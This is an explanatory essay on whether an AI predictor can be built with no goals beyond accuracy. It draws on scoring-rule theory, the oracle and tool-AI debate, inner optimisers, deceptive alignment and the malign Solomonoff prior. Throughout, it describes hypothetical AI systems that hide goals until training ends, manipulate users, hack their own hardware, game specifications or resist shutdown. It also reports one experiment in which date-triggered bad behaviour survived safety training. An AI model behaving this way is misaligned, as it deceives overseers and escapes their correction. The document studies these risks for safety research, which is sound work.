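# Can an optimiser be designed to have no goals beyond accurate prediction?

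## What would it mean for a system to have no goal beyond accurate prediction?

A predictor is a system that takes a question and returns probabilities for the possible answers. A weather model, for example, might give a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) want to build predictors that can handle much harder questions, about drugs, public policy or the behaviour of other AI systems, without having any aims of their own. People still disagree about whether this is possible, partly because they mean different things by "having no aims".

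A system with no goal beyond accurate prediction is appealing as a replacement for agents, which are systems that select their outputs or actions because of the outcomes they lead to. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) observe that the leading AI companies increasingly build agents, and that nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals in a way that rules out unwanted behaviour. They also argue that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to preserve itself and gain power, because both help with nearly any other goal. A predictor without goals would have no such reasons. They foresee scientists using one to speed up research, and AI developers using one to build more capable systems without relying on agents. It could also act as a guardrail by estimating how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action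 if the risk is too high.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives sample questions such as whether a spacecraft will achieve orbit, whether a drug will treat a lung disease, and whether running a piece of code will create a security risk. The last question shows why the absence of goals matters as much as accuracy, since we would have little reason to trust the answer if the system had a stake in the code being run.

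### A weather forecaster, taken apart

Suppose a neural network takes today's pressure, humidity and wind and returns a probability of rain tomorrow. Its designers start with random settings and thirty years of weather records. A training program runs the network on each past day, compares the probability with whether it rained the next day, and slightly adjusts the settings in the direction that would have lowered the error. The training program is an optimiser, which is a process that searches possibilities (here, the network's settings) for those that score well on some criterion. That criterion is the training objective, and the trained network is the predictor.

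Nothing described so far requires a goal. A goal is an outcome that a system selects its outputs or actions to bring about. Suppose the finished network overstated the chance of rain on uncertain days because higher figures lead more people to carry umbrellas. Keeping commuters dry would then be one of its goals, and the network would be an agent even though its only action is to print a number.

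As a rough test, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents in *Discovering Agents* as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. If commuters began to discount the bulletin, the network that aims to get them to carry umbrellas would push its figures still higher. The plain forecaster's figures would stay the same even if nobody read the bulletin, because the weather would be the same.

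### Why honest forecasts score best

Probability forecasts are hard to score because a single day's weather can't show whether a 70% chance of rain was right. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) describes how this affected meteorologists. Forecasters often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their score than to work out the weather, so they might forecast something other than what they expected. Brier proposed penalising the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. He illustrated the rule with ten actual forecasts, covering a period in which it rained three times. On his scale, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst), the forecaster scored 0.19. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42.

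A common choice for training neural networks is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to whatever happened. A forecaster who says 0.9 pays 0.105 if it rains and 2.303 if it stays dry. Saying 0.7 costs 0.357 in the wet and 1.204 in the dry. Now let the true probability of rain be 0.7. The expected costs are:

- Reporting 0.7: 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 ≈ 0.61
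- Reporting 0.9: 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 ≈ 0.76

The exaggerated forecast does slightly better on wet days and much worse on dry ones. More generally, if the true probability is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is lowest only when p equals q.

Some plausible-looking scores do not behave this way. The table gives the expected penalty for four reports under log loss, the squared gap between the report and the outcome, and the plain gap, again with a true probability of 0.7.

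| Reported chance of rain | Log loss | Squared gap | Plain gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A forecaster who believes rain is 70% likely and is scored on the plain gap between forecast and outcome gets the best expected score by announcing that rain is certain. Log loss and the squared gap are proper scoring rules, which means that stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper when no other report does equally well, and both of these rules qualify. The guarantee depends on the forecast not affecting the event, as Hudson (2025) stresses in *Joint Scoring Rules*. A published inflation forecast, unlike a weather bulletin, can affect what it predicts.

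The choice of penalty can also bias a network's predictions. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a classifier (a network that assigns cases to categories) has no preference if its designers train it with log loss, but acquires one if they put double weight on one category. In the rain example, doubling the weight on rainy days moves the best report from 0.70 to about 0.82. Such a bias is serious in a guardrail, but it is not a goal in the sense defined above, because the network does not choose its figures to make anything happen.

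*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) splits the expected score under these rules into two parts, entropy and divergence. Of the exaggerating forecaster's 0.76 penalty, about 0.61 is entropy, which comes from the weather being uncertain and applies even to a perfect forecaster. The other 0.15 is divergence, which comes from reporting the wrong number. Honest reporting removes the divergence, but the entropy can shrink only if the weather becomes easier to predict or the forecaster learns something new about it.

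Brier had in mind human forecasters who wanted good scores. The early theory of proper scoring did too, and treated the score as an incentive. Waghmare and Ziegel show that the same inequality also has a different use in statistics. A statistician can fit a model by choosing the settings with the lowest average penalty on past data, and under suitable conditions the model's probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow. With log loss, this is the classical method of maximum likelihood. The method doesn't require the fitted model to care about its score. The mathematics establishes which report is best, but not whether the trained forecaster is trying to do well.

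### Three things the phrase could mean

Saying that a system has no goal beyond accurate prediction may mean only that accuracy was the sole criterion in its training. Anyone can arrange this, and the designers of the rain network already have. But a great many different networks would score well on thirty years of records, so we can't tell from the training criterion what is going on inside the one that training happened to find.

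Taken at face value, though, the phrase suggests a finished system whose goal is to be accurate. That goal is not harmless, because accuracy depends on what the weather does as well as on the forecast. A forecaster with the goal of keeping its losses low over the coming years has a use for more weather stations and computers, and a reason to object to being switched off. It also has a reason to make the weather more predictable. If it could seed clouds until the chance of rain was 99%, the average loss of an honest forecast would fall from 0.61 to about 0.06.

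According to Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a known problem with question-answering systems is that they can make questions easier to answer by simplifying or controlling the world, or by steering users towards easy and useless questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same worry as an objection to its own design. If any persistent goal tends to produce subgoals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, then so does the goal of predicting accurately. A system that cared only about its present answer, and could not affect what it was predicting, would have little to gain from more resources. The risk grows as the goal extends further beyond the present answer and as the system gains more means to pursue it.

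Such a system would have no goals at all, not even accuracy. It receives a question, computes an answer and stops. Its answers may be very good, as a pocket calculator's are, but it takes no steps to keep them good. Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate this with two theories that fit all past observations equally well. Their system would average over both theories rather than look for an experiment to decide between them. Suppose two equally well-supported models of a coming storm give a 90% and a 50% chance of rain. A forecaster with no goals reports 70%. If the forecaster had accuracy as a goal, it might still report 70%, but it would also have a reason to get a weather balloon launched to collect data that could decide between the models.

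The two forecasters ordinarily give the same forecast, because the honest forecast is also the one with the lowest expected loss. A record of good forecasts therefore cannot by itself show whether the network was pursuing a good score. The two would differ visibly only when the forecaster could influence its data, its users or the event, which is also when the difference would matter.

The main current proposals aim for a system with no goals at all. They train for accuracy in the hope of producing such a system, but they treat having accuracy as a goal as one of the failures to avoid. Bengio and colleagues, whose Scientist AI is the most developed of these designs, call the intended predictor "disinterested", meaning that its answers do not depend on any preference about what those answers cause. They use "honest" in a similar sense, meaning that the prior assumptions, the class of models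 and the data determine the answer, regardless of its usefulness for bringing something about. A disinterested predictor can therefore still be wrong, for example because it has poor data or too little computing power. It can also predict the consequences of actions, and even describe in detail how a liar would behave, because predicting what an agent will do is different from being an agent.

### Oracles and tools

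The older idea is the oracle, an AI system confined to answering questions. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this debate took place, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Re: Passive AI*, a 2005 post to the SL4 mailing list, Bostrom argued that a wise user could ask an oracle questions whose answers would make later steps safer. He thought it might be easier to persuade people to ask a few wise questions first than to persuade them to build a friendly AI that transforms the world.

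Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, gave the idea its first long treatment. They defined an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions, reviewed methods for controlling one, and concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable difficulties. The definition restricts an oracle's actions but not its goals, so an oracle could still use its answers to pursue goals. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, expected most oracles to have a motive to manipulate their users through the content of their answers.

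Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that the literature treated an oracle as an agent trapped in a box. The objection appeared in his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and a LessWrong member reposted the passage as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky proposed "tool AI" instead, modelled on Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores each one by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings, and the program has no reason to deceive them into accepting it.

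Karnofsky distinguished agents from tools by their instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed body of data. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool summarises the calculation for a person to read. A tool can also report that more data would help, without collecting the data itself. He wrote that such a system has "no motivations and no driving utility function of any kind". A route planner is an optimiser, since it searches for routes that score well. But it ranks the routes by what would happen if someone drove them, and takes no account of what would happen if the screen displayed them. This shows roughly how a system could search hard without having any goal concerning the effects of its output.

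Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known researcher, replied the same year. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, a later review of the exchange, summarises him as arguing that tool AI is not trivial to build and is not obviously the way people should or will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's). Much of his argument for the first point concerned the seemingly harmless step in which the tool explains its plan to the user. A plan that rests on billions of calculations can't be displayed as easily as a road map, so something has to choose which explanation to give. Suppose the designers tell the weather system to pick whichever bulletin leaves readers with the most accurate beliefs. The system is then choosing its output for its effect on people's minds, which makes it an agent by the definition above, even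 though the designers only asked it to inform people.

Yudkowsky's second point has held up as a forecast. Karnofsky had argued that tool AI should be the default expectation because nearly all existing software could run that way, but by 2025 Bengio and colleagues were alarmed that the industry was intent on building agents. This is evidence about what companies choose to build, but it does not settle whether a capable system without goals could exist.

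In an essay that Karnofsky quotes, Yudkowsky considered the suggestion that an AI might simply answer questions and so need no goals. He replied that it would need goals to decide how to think, because it must plan what to learn and pick good answers out of an enormous space of possible ones. Karnofsky found the passage vague and thought it did not explain why a powerful search could not work like a route planner.

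## Does predicting well require choosing means to an end?

The passage Karnofsky found vague, on why an oracle would need goals to decide how to think, comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), a blog post about proposals for a superintelligent oracle. Yudkowsky wrote that such a machine has to plan what to learn, pick out answers, distil what its sensors take in, and improve its own code until it can do all this well. He thought people overlook this work because answering a question feels effortless. Someone who says "7:30" when asked the time doesn't notice wanting anything, but the answer depends on a brain shaped for answering and on a watch the person has bought and knows how to read.

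Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, turn this into an explicit argument in order to rebut it. They are concerned with systems trained to imitate people, which they treat as predictors of what a person would do next. The "Attention Director Argument", as Cohen and Hutter call it, runs roughly as follows:

1. Imitating a person means predicting what that person would do.
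2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention and what to think about.
3. Those decisions must serve a goal, which is to arrive at an accurate prediction.
4. Most goals are best served by first gaining complete control over humanity, if possible, and directing all available resources towards the goal.
5. The part of the system that directs attention will recognise this and act on it.

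Yudkowsky's original post is looser than this. He argued that powerful optimisation has side effects nobody foresees. His example was natural selection, which favoured only replication but produced humans, who altered much of the Earth's land. He did not write that most goals favour taking control, though he did imagine an oracle that fills the universe with tiny users asking tiny questions. He also had in mind a system that plans its own learning and rewrites its own code, which is much more than directing attention. He allowed that someone might build an oracle, but thought it would be very hard to confine its effects to the answers its programmers intended.

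Refuting the five steps therefore doesn't refute his more modest claim that a very capable question-answerer must contain a powerful search. Cohen and Hutter attack the steps about gaining control, but they don't dispute the claim about search.

### How much of the thinking has to be directed

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) give the example of predicting what will appear tomorrow on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. A predictor can't model the whole world in equal detail, so it has to concentrate on the parts relevant to the question. The researchers think any competent predictor will probably need some planning machinery to manage its own time and attention.

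Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, reached a similar view while reconstructing the case that Yudkowsky and others had made. When people reason about hard problems, they choose a strategy and decide what to focus on. Christiano thought it unclear which prediction problems require such choices. A network trained directly on examples might manage anything that a person can do in a tenth of a second. But intelligent agents are clearly hard to predict without making them. To predict a grandmaster's next move, a system needs to work out which moves are good, and that may take the same kind of reasoning that the grandmaster uses. A proposal that requires "just" a predictor may therefore already contain the machinery for choosing means to ends. Christiano accepted most of this argument, but not the conclusions that others drew from it about how to do safety research. Cohen and Hutter,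 replying to a related argument, also point out that working out a good plan is different from carrying it out.

A system can also allocate attention without deciding anything. The rain network does the same arithmetic on every day's readings, whatever the weather. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) says that classical game-playing programs typically explore possible moves in a fixed order, down to a set depth, with rules for cutting off irrelevant branches. The designers chose this procedure in advance, and the program follows it.

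However, fixed procedures waste effort. A program that spends less time on hopeless or highly predictable lines of play can find better moves with the same amount of work, and Hay and colleagues' methods for choosing what to simulate outperformed earlier ones at the board game Go. So good prediction doesn't logically require choosing what to think about, but a predictor that never does so will be less accurate or need more computing time. This disadvantage will probably grow as the questions get harder.

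### Goals about a calculation and goals about the world

Hay and colleagues formally distinguish choosing a computation from choosing an action. The "metalevel" problem is which possibilities to explore next, and the "object-level" problem is which action to take in the real world. The statistician I. J. Good proposed controlling chess programs in this way in 1968. At each stage, the program has the results of the simulations it has run so far, and it can either run another or stop and take the action that now looks best. Its score is the estimated value of that action minus cN, where N is the number of simulations it ran and c is the penalty for each one. The best policy is the one with the highest expected score.

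One of their examples works well for chess. Suppose a program must choose between a safe move, which wins half the time, and a queen sacrifice, which wins either one third or two thirds of the time, with both equally likely. The two moves look equally good, at 0.5. The program can now play out the sacrifice once in simulation:

- If the simulated game is a win, the estimate for the sacrifice rises to 5/9, and the program chooses it.
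- If the simulated game is a loss, the estimate falls to 4/9, and the program plays the safe move, which is still worth 1/2.

Both results are equally likely, so the program can expect ½ × 5/9 + ½ × 1/2 ≈ 0.528. The simulation adds about 0.028 to the program's expected result and is worth running if the resources it uses are worth less than that.

The program is choosing means to an end here, but the means are simulations and the end is a better-informed choice of move. Its options don't include buying a faster computer or stopping the operator from switching it off, so even a perfect solution to the problem would do neither. The best policy also stops calculating eventually. Hay and colleagues prove that the expected number of simulations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c.

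A goal about the computation aims at an outcome inside the calculation, such as a sharper estimate of what a move is worth. A goal about the world aims at something outside it, such as winning more games this year. A disinterested predictor can have goals about the computation, because its answers still don't depend on what they would cause. The claim that gaining control is the best way to achieve most goals is plausible for goals about the world, at least ambitious ones. The Attention Director Argument needs more support because it applies this claim to a goal about a computation.

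### A chess engine and the room around it

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. In the published transcript of his talk (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*), the robot resists being turned off, breaks into other machines to copy itself and tries to steal resources. A robot that is off plays no more chess, so by its own values it should avoid any action that lets someone turn it off. This follows well enough for the kind of system Omohundro defined at the start of the talk, which takes actions in the world because they are likely to accomplish its goal, but an ordinary chess engine isn't that kind of system.

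A chess engine lists the legal moves, follows the promising ones through several replies and estimates who is winning at the end of each line. It may spend most of its time on a queen sacrifice because the outcome there is hard to judge. If a cleaner is about to unplug the engine's computer, or an idle computer nearby could double its speed, that affects how well the engine will play. But neither fact enters its search, because every branch of the search is a sequence of chess moves. More processing power would let the engine look further along those branches, but none of them would include a way to stop the cleaner.

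*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, argues against Omohundro that a chess program's goals have meaning only within the search space its designers defined, so the program by definition cannot pursue them outside that space. The post concedes that a program whose options extended beyond the game could be expected to find the tactics that worried Omohundro.

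"Impossible by definition" is too strong, because the engine runs on a physical machine that affects things outside the box. As Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008, even a spinning hard drive has tiny gravitational effects on them. Running the engine also warms the office, but the engine doesn't choose its moves to produce any of these effects.

Several things would have to change for the search to extend to the room. The table compares the ordinary engine with one that its designers have given a camera and also trained to predict what will happen in the office.

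| What the search would need | Ordinary engine | Engine that also predicts the room |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the room, including the cleaner and the plug | No | Yes |
| Options that reach the room, such as a warning on the screen | No | Not from prediction alone |
| Estimates of how each option would change the room | No | Much of the knowledge, but nothing yet applies it to the engine's own options |
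| A criterion that ranks the resulting states of the room | No | No |

The engine with the camera might report an 80% chance that the computer is about to lose power. It would then have information about the plug as a weather model has information about a storm. This is a significant change, because a system that can predict the whole world has most of the information that a dangerous plan would require. But the engine still has no criterion that ranks a room with the plug in above a room with the plug out. Its search still doesn't include things it could do to the cleaner, and something else would have to connect the information to the search.

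### Could the search come to include the world?

Cohen and Hutter argue that the connection is unlikely to form. Suppose a predictor contains a part that chooses what to think about in order to predict accurately. To choose well, this part needs a model of what its choices do. In the simpler model, which they call Model N, its choices affect only the calculation in progress. In Model M, its choices change the state of a computer on Earth, and through that computer the rest of the world. Both models fit the past equally well, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no visible effect outside until it produces an output. Model M is more complicated, so a learner that favours simple explanations should settle on Model N. It would then have no reason to look for a hardware flaw that would let it affect anything else.

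Cohen and Hutter respond to the obvious objection that a predictor of human behaviour must already know a great deal about the Earth, including the computer it runs on. They argue that this knowledge isn't enough for the attention-directing part to compare its options. That part must also work out what would happen if it chose differently, and the facts about the Earth include only the choice it actually makes. It therefore needs an extra rule for inserting each option into its picture of the Earth, and any such rule adds complexity. They also note that gaining control makes most sense for long-term goals, and making one accurate prediction is a very short-term goal.

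This argument is persuasive for a search that learns only from the results of its own past choices. It is less persuasive for a system that already reasons about what would happen if someone altered a given computer, because the extra rule might be quite short. Cohen and Hutter show that Model M requires something extra, but not how much.

Hubinger and colleagues take the danger more seriously. A model that manages its own resources efficiently might also treat the rest of the world as an "internal cognitive resource", and start to optimise the world to help it make predictions. They think a system can have the right boundary between itself and the world, but that it would be very difficult to tell from its behaviour whether it does. They hope that the right boundary is the more natural one for training to produce, or that researchers can check it by looking inside the network. Cohen and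 Hutter's comparison of the two models is in effect an argument that the right boundary is more natural.

Lauro Langosco, also an AI safety researcher, has argued that a predictor might well become a "consequentialist", meaning a system that pursues its objective through a wide range of actions and doesn't ignore any route to it. If the objective is taken literally, the best way to predict what a camera will show is to seize the camera and feed it a blank image for ever. Restricting the predictor's answers wouldn't remove the problem, because the predictor might hack the computer it runs on by altering its own internal activity. More computing power could lower its loss. In the earlier example of two storm models, a finer simulation that settled whether the chance of rain was 90% or 50% would cut the expected log loss from 0.61 to about 0.51.

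Langosco expects a predictor to use such an opportunity mainly because of how its abilities would generalise. A capable predictor makes thousands of decisions a second about which inputs to attend to, which computations to put first and when to stop. Training has shaped all of these decisions to serve the objective, and the system became general because generality improved its predictions. Once it was able to hack the hardware, it would naturally use that ability for the same purpose. Langosco grants that this doesn't necessarily follow, and offers it as a default assumption for people without better information.

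Critics replied that this describes an advanced consequentialist locked in a box and told to predict, and that nobody makes predictors that way. The standard method, used for the rain network, is to fit a model to past records and then extrapolate. Nothing the network does can change those records, so training never favours a network for making the weather easier to predict. Langosco, who had also assumed fixed records, answered that a general enough system could work out how to influence events after its release, even without practice. The critics doubted that training would ever produce such a system, because a partly developed version would sometimes give up accuracy for influence, and training would correct that. It remains open whether a more complete inner optimiser, meaning a search that training has produced inside the model and that has its own criterion, could escape correction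 by hiding its aims.

The critics' reply is more convincing about the weather than about the computer. A network that gained extra processing power during training could lower its loss even on thirty-year-old records. The isolation of the hardware prevents this, and Cohen and Hutter also argue that a system that has never seen its calculations affect the outside world has no reason to try to affect it.

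### When a computation is also an action

Yudkowsky restated his view with Nate Soares in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use "steering" to mean bringing about chosen outcomes, and they count choosing which thoughts to think, and in what order, as steering. This conflates the two kinds of goal that are separate in the chess engine. But they also give an example that isn't answered by pointing to the chess engine. To predict the physical world, a system sometimes needs to design and carry out experiments. If it finds halfway through that its apparatus needs stronger magnets, it has to get them.

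*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the book in the magazine *Reason*, replies that this only means that systems which aren't agents can't make certain predictions. A weather model that can run experiments will be more accurate than one that can't, but it doesn't thereby control the weather. The review is right about the loss of accuracy, which the designers of Scientist AI accept when they have their system average over rival theories instead of seeking data to decide between them. Its point about control doesn't address the worry. A weather model that launches its own balloons may have no power over the weather, but its search now includes actions that affect the world, and it chooses what happens to balloons, airspace and budgets for the sake of accuracy.

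Many current systems have such options. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, uses the theory of choosing computations but warns that it doesn't fully apply to them. Such an agent may have to act on its environment to make an observation, and a single tool may both return information and press buttons. Cohen and Hutter's premise that the system's choices have never had a visible effect outside the calculation is false for this kind of agent. It has a long record of such effects to learn from, and Model N no longer fits its past.

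Systems that learn from the results of their actions do find ways to score highly that their designers didn't intend. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built tasks that allowed this in eight settings, five of which involved no coding. Every model they tested did it at a non-negligible rate in most of the settings. The rate rose substantially when developers used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, to train models to reason. The models in these tests could take unintended actions, whereas a network fitted to old weather records can only return a number. If a developer gave that network tools and trained it on how well its forecasts turned out after it used them, it would have much of what the chess engine lacked.

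## Could training for accuracy produce a predictor with hidden goals?

Suppose two networks that forecast rain give identical forecasts for every day in the thirty years of weather records. One works out the chance of rain and reports it, whatever the date. The other does the same for every date in the records, but on later dates, when commuters will be reading the bulletin, it raises its figures to get more of them to carry umbrellas. Both have the same log loss on the roughly 11,000 recorded days, so that score gives no reason to prefer either. More old records wouldn't help, because the networks differ only on dates after the records end.

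The umbrella network could work without a built-in rule about dates. It could instead search for the forecast that would keep commuters driest, and know enough about its situation to work out that the training program will change its settings if it exaggerates during training. It would then forecast without exaggerating until training ended. A designer who trains only for accuracy therefore needs another reason to expect the plain forecaster.

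### When training favours an inner search

The network that a training program finds may be an optimiser too. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls such a network a "mesa-optimiser", or inner optimiser. The network must do the searching itself, using a criterion represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because only its designer did any searching. An inner optimiser's criterion is whatever produced good scores during training, which need not be the training objective. In one of the paper's examples, an agent is trained to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. Searching for red objects would score as well as searching for doors in those mazes, but not in a maze with blue doors.

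Training will tend to produce an inner search when searching scores better than a stock of learned rules. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model. The training program has P bits of optimisation to spend, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. The network will face N situations that each need a different policy. If the network does x bits of searching for itself in each situation, and building a network that can do so costs f(x) bits, the total optimisation per situation is

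(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose each bit of inner search takes ten bits of training effort to produce, so that f(x) = 10x. With five situations, an extra bit of search adds 1 to the total but takes away 10/5 = 2, so learned rules do better. With a thousand situations, it adds 1 and takes away only 0.01. The advantage of building a network that searches therefore grows as the task becomes more varied.

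Pressure towards simple networks also makes search more likely. A general method for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze, so training might produce the general method even if it used only that maze. Search is also more likely in larger networks, in networks that can store intermediate results, and in tasks that involve predicting people, since people search for plans themselves. A penalty on computing time makes search less likely. Training by small adjustments does too, because a partly developed search procedure may not improve the score enough for training to complete it.

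A network that predicts rain for one city meets few of these conditions. A predictor trained on much of the internet's text meets most of them, since people wrote the text and its subjects vary widely. But an inner search does not necessarily involve a worrying hidden goal, because it may concern only the calculation, like the chess engine's search through possible moves.

### Why an inner optimiser might wait

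The umbrella network is a case of what Hubinger and colleagues call "deceptive alignment": an inner optimiser serves the training objective for now because this protects some other goal. They give three conditions for it:

1. The inner optimiser's goal extends beyond the next change to its settings.
2. It can model the fact that training selects it for a particular objective, and has some idea of what that objective is.
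3. It expects the threat of modification to go away eventually.

The paper illustrates the incentive with a robot on a small grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible over five runs. Only the first two runs are training. If the robot goes to B in the first run, the training program changes its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the other three.

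The example shows that waiting can be the best strategy for a system that already has such a goal and knows its situation. Training a pure predictor gives less reason to expect that goal or that knowledge. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that this training scores each answer separately and doesn't reward a network for anything it achieves later. Knowing its own situation also adds little to a network's accuracy at first, though it would eventually help the network predict text about AI companies or other AI systems.

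The same work argues that prediction is an unusually easy goal to instil because it is so simple. Deceptive alignment has an advantage when the intended goal is complicated. "Satisfy human preferences", for instance, takes a lot of information to specify, even for a system with an excellent model of the world. A network could do without most of that information by having some simple long-term goal and working out during training what its developers wanted. This would save much less information if the intended goal were prediction, because once a network has a good model of the world, "report what is most likely" takes about as little information to specify as any rival goal.

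The network also has to learn what it is predicting. The rain records come from a gauge, perhaps at an airport, so the network could learn to predict either rain or gauge readings, which would differ if someone parked a lorry over the gauge. For a text predictor, the equivalent is a rule for which writings count, such as everything that appears on certain websites between 2015 and 2022. A power-seeking network wouldn't need to store such a rule, since it could give whichever answers brought it the most power. *Conditioning Predictive Models* therefore recommends collecting data in as simple a way as possible, to keep this rule simple. It concludes that predictors present the easiest version of the hidden-goal problem its researchers know of, though it doesn't claim that the problem is easy. It also warns that a network needs the mechanisms of long-term planning to predict people, and that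 later reinforcement learning could lead the network to use them for its own goals.

### Would training remove the hidden search?

Cohen and Hutter doubt that deceptive alignment would arise in a system that learns to imitate people. They argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would imitate people very poorly, and training pushes towards good imitation. This puts the burden of proof on those who expect deceptive alignment, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the umbrella network also forecasts excellently throughout training. Cohen and Hutter also note that the grid robot and similar examples concern reinforcement learning, and that evidence about one kind of training doesn't necessarily apply to another.

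They also object, more specifically, that the hidden search would have a reason to wait only if it believed that its world will continue after the next change to the network's settings, and that some later version of the network is in a relevant sense still itself. A search would help prediction just as much if it relied on the simpler Model N, in which its choices affect only the current calculation. A planner also doesn't need any view about what "it" is, as current planning programs show.

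Cohen and Hutter also argue that the hidden search couldn't protect itself from training. The umbrella network must contain a part that works out the honest forecast. During training, the search is useful only if it approves that forecast every time, which doesn't require a search. Training should therefore replace the search with a fixed "yes", or put its settings to better use, such as spotting days when the forecast tends to be wrong. Two networks with equal scores can thus fare differently under further training, because training also acts on the parts that compute their answers.

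They hedge this argument because it depends on how the network is built. For example, the search and the honest forecaster might share settings. In reply, they describe a network that learns to recognise both pictures and music, and whose developers then train it only on pictures. Its ability with music will fade as the shared settings adapt to pictures, and they expect the hidden search to fade in the same way.

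The argument is weakest if the search also improves prediction. A capable predictor probably needs some search to decide which parts of a problem deserve attention, which a rock can't do. If that search came with a further goal, training couldn't remove both without losing accuracy. It might remove only the goal, but the comparison with a rock doesn't show that it would. There is also some evidence that unwanted behaviour can outlast further training. A later edition of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to behave well or badly depending on the calendar date. In the largest models, the bad behaviour often survived later safety training. But the researchers had planted this behaviour deliberately, and safety training is short compared with the training that creates a model, so the result doesn't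 show whether a hidden search would fade over a longer period.

### Agents inside a hypothesis

In 2016 Paul Christiano described another way hidden goals might get into a predictor, one that applies even to an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power. Such a predictor treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where its data come from. It gives each program a starting weight of 2^(−n), where n is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. The probability of a sequence is the sum of the weights of all the programs that print it. This scheme is called the universal prior, or the Solomonoff prior.

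A program that is 10 bits shorter than another starts with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight, and the ratio stays the same while both match the data perfectly. When they first disagree, if no other program matters, the predictor gives a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%, to the shorter program's answer. If the longer program gives twice as much probability as the shorter one to what actually happens each day, their weights will be equal after ten days. But evidence can't change the ratio while the two make the same predictions, and Christiano worries about a program that predicts correctly until a chosen moment.

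Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument in detail:

1. A very short program can specify a whole universe with simple laws. Xu uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. He guesses that the rules, a starting pattern and an instruction for reading out one cell would take about 16 bytes, or at any rate between 10 and 1,000.
2. The universal prior doesn't penalise long running times, so the program can run until intelligent agents evolve in its universe.
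3. These agents discover that their physics is simple. They infer that predictors in other universes will give weight to whatever a program reads out of theirs.
4. They work out where people use such predictors for important decisions, and arrange for the readable part of their own universe to show the data those people have seen.
5. The program now predicts correctly and keeps its weight. When a decision comes that the agents care about, they show something else.

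In this scenario, the predictor weighs hypotheses as its definition requires and has no goals of its own, but one of the leading hypotheses contains agents with goals.

A more direct explanation isn't necessarily shorter, because it has to specify our universe and then pick out one particular sensor in it, which takes a great deal of information. The agents can concentrate on the cases that matter to them. Xu guesses that they would care about only one in a million to one in a billion universes, those whose version of the prior favours them, and about perhaps one decision in a thousand. Ignoring the other universes would gain them 20 to 30 bits, and ignoring the other decisions another 10, which would give their hypothesis between a billion and a trillion times as much weight. These numbers are guesses, but they show how a roundabout explanation could make up for its length.

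Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then cheats need not take more code than one that only predicts correctly. The program simulates a universe, and the cheating comes from what the inhabitants decide to do, so the code needs no instruction to cheat.

Cohen and Hutter reply that there is always a simpler hypothesis than the one with agents. Suppose the agents pick at random from the important worlds that they could exploit, and happen to pick ours. A program could pick from the same set of worlds directly and leave out the agents. Both programs have to locate the right sensor in the right world, so including the agents doesn't make that part any shorter. And if the version with agents were simpler, we ought to believe that some demon has been feeding us our own experiences. The disagreement depends on whether a program can state which worlds are important and exploitable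 in less space than it takes to describe a universe whose inhabitants would work this out for themselves, and neither side has shown how to measure this.

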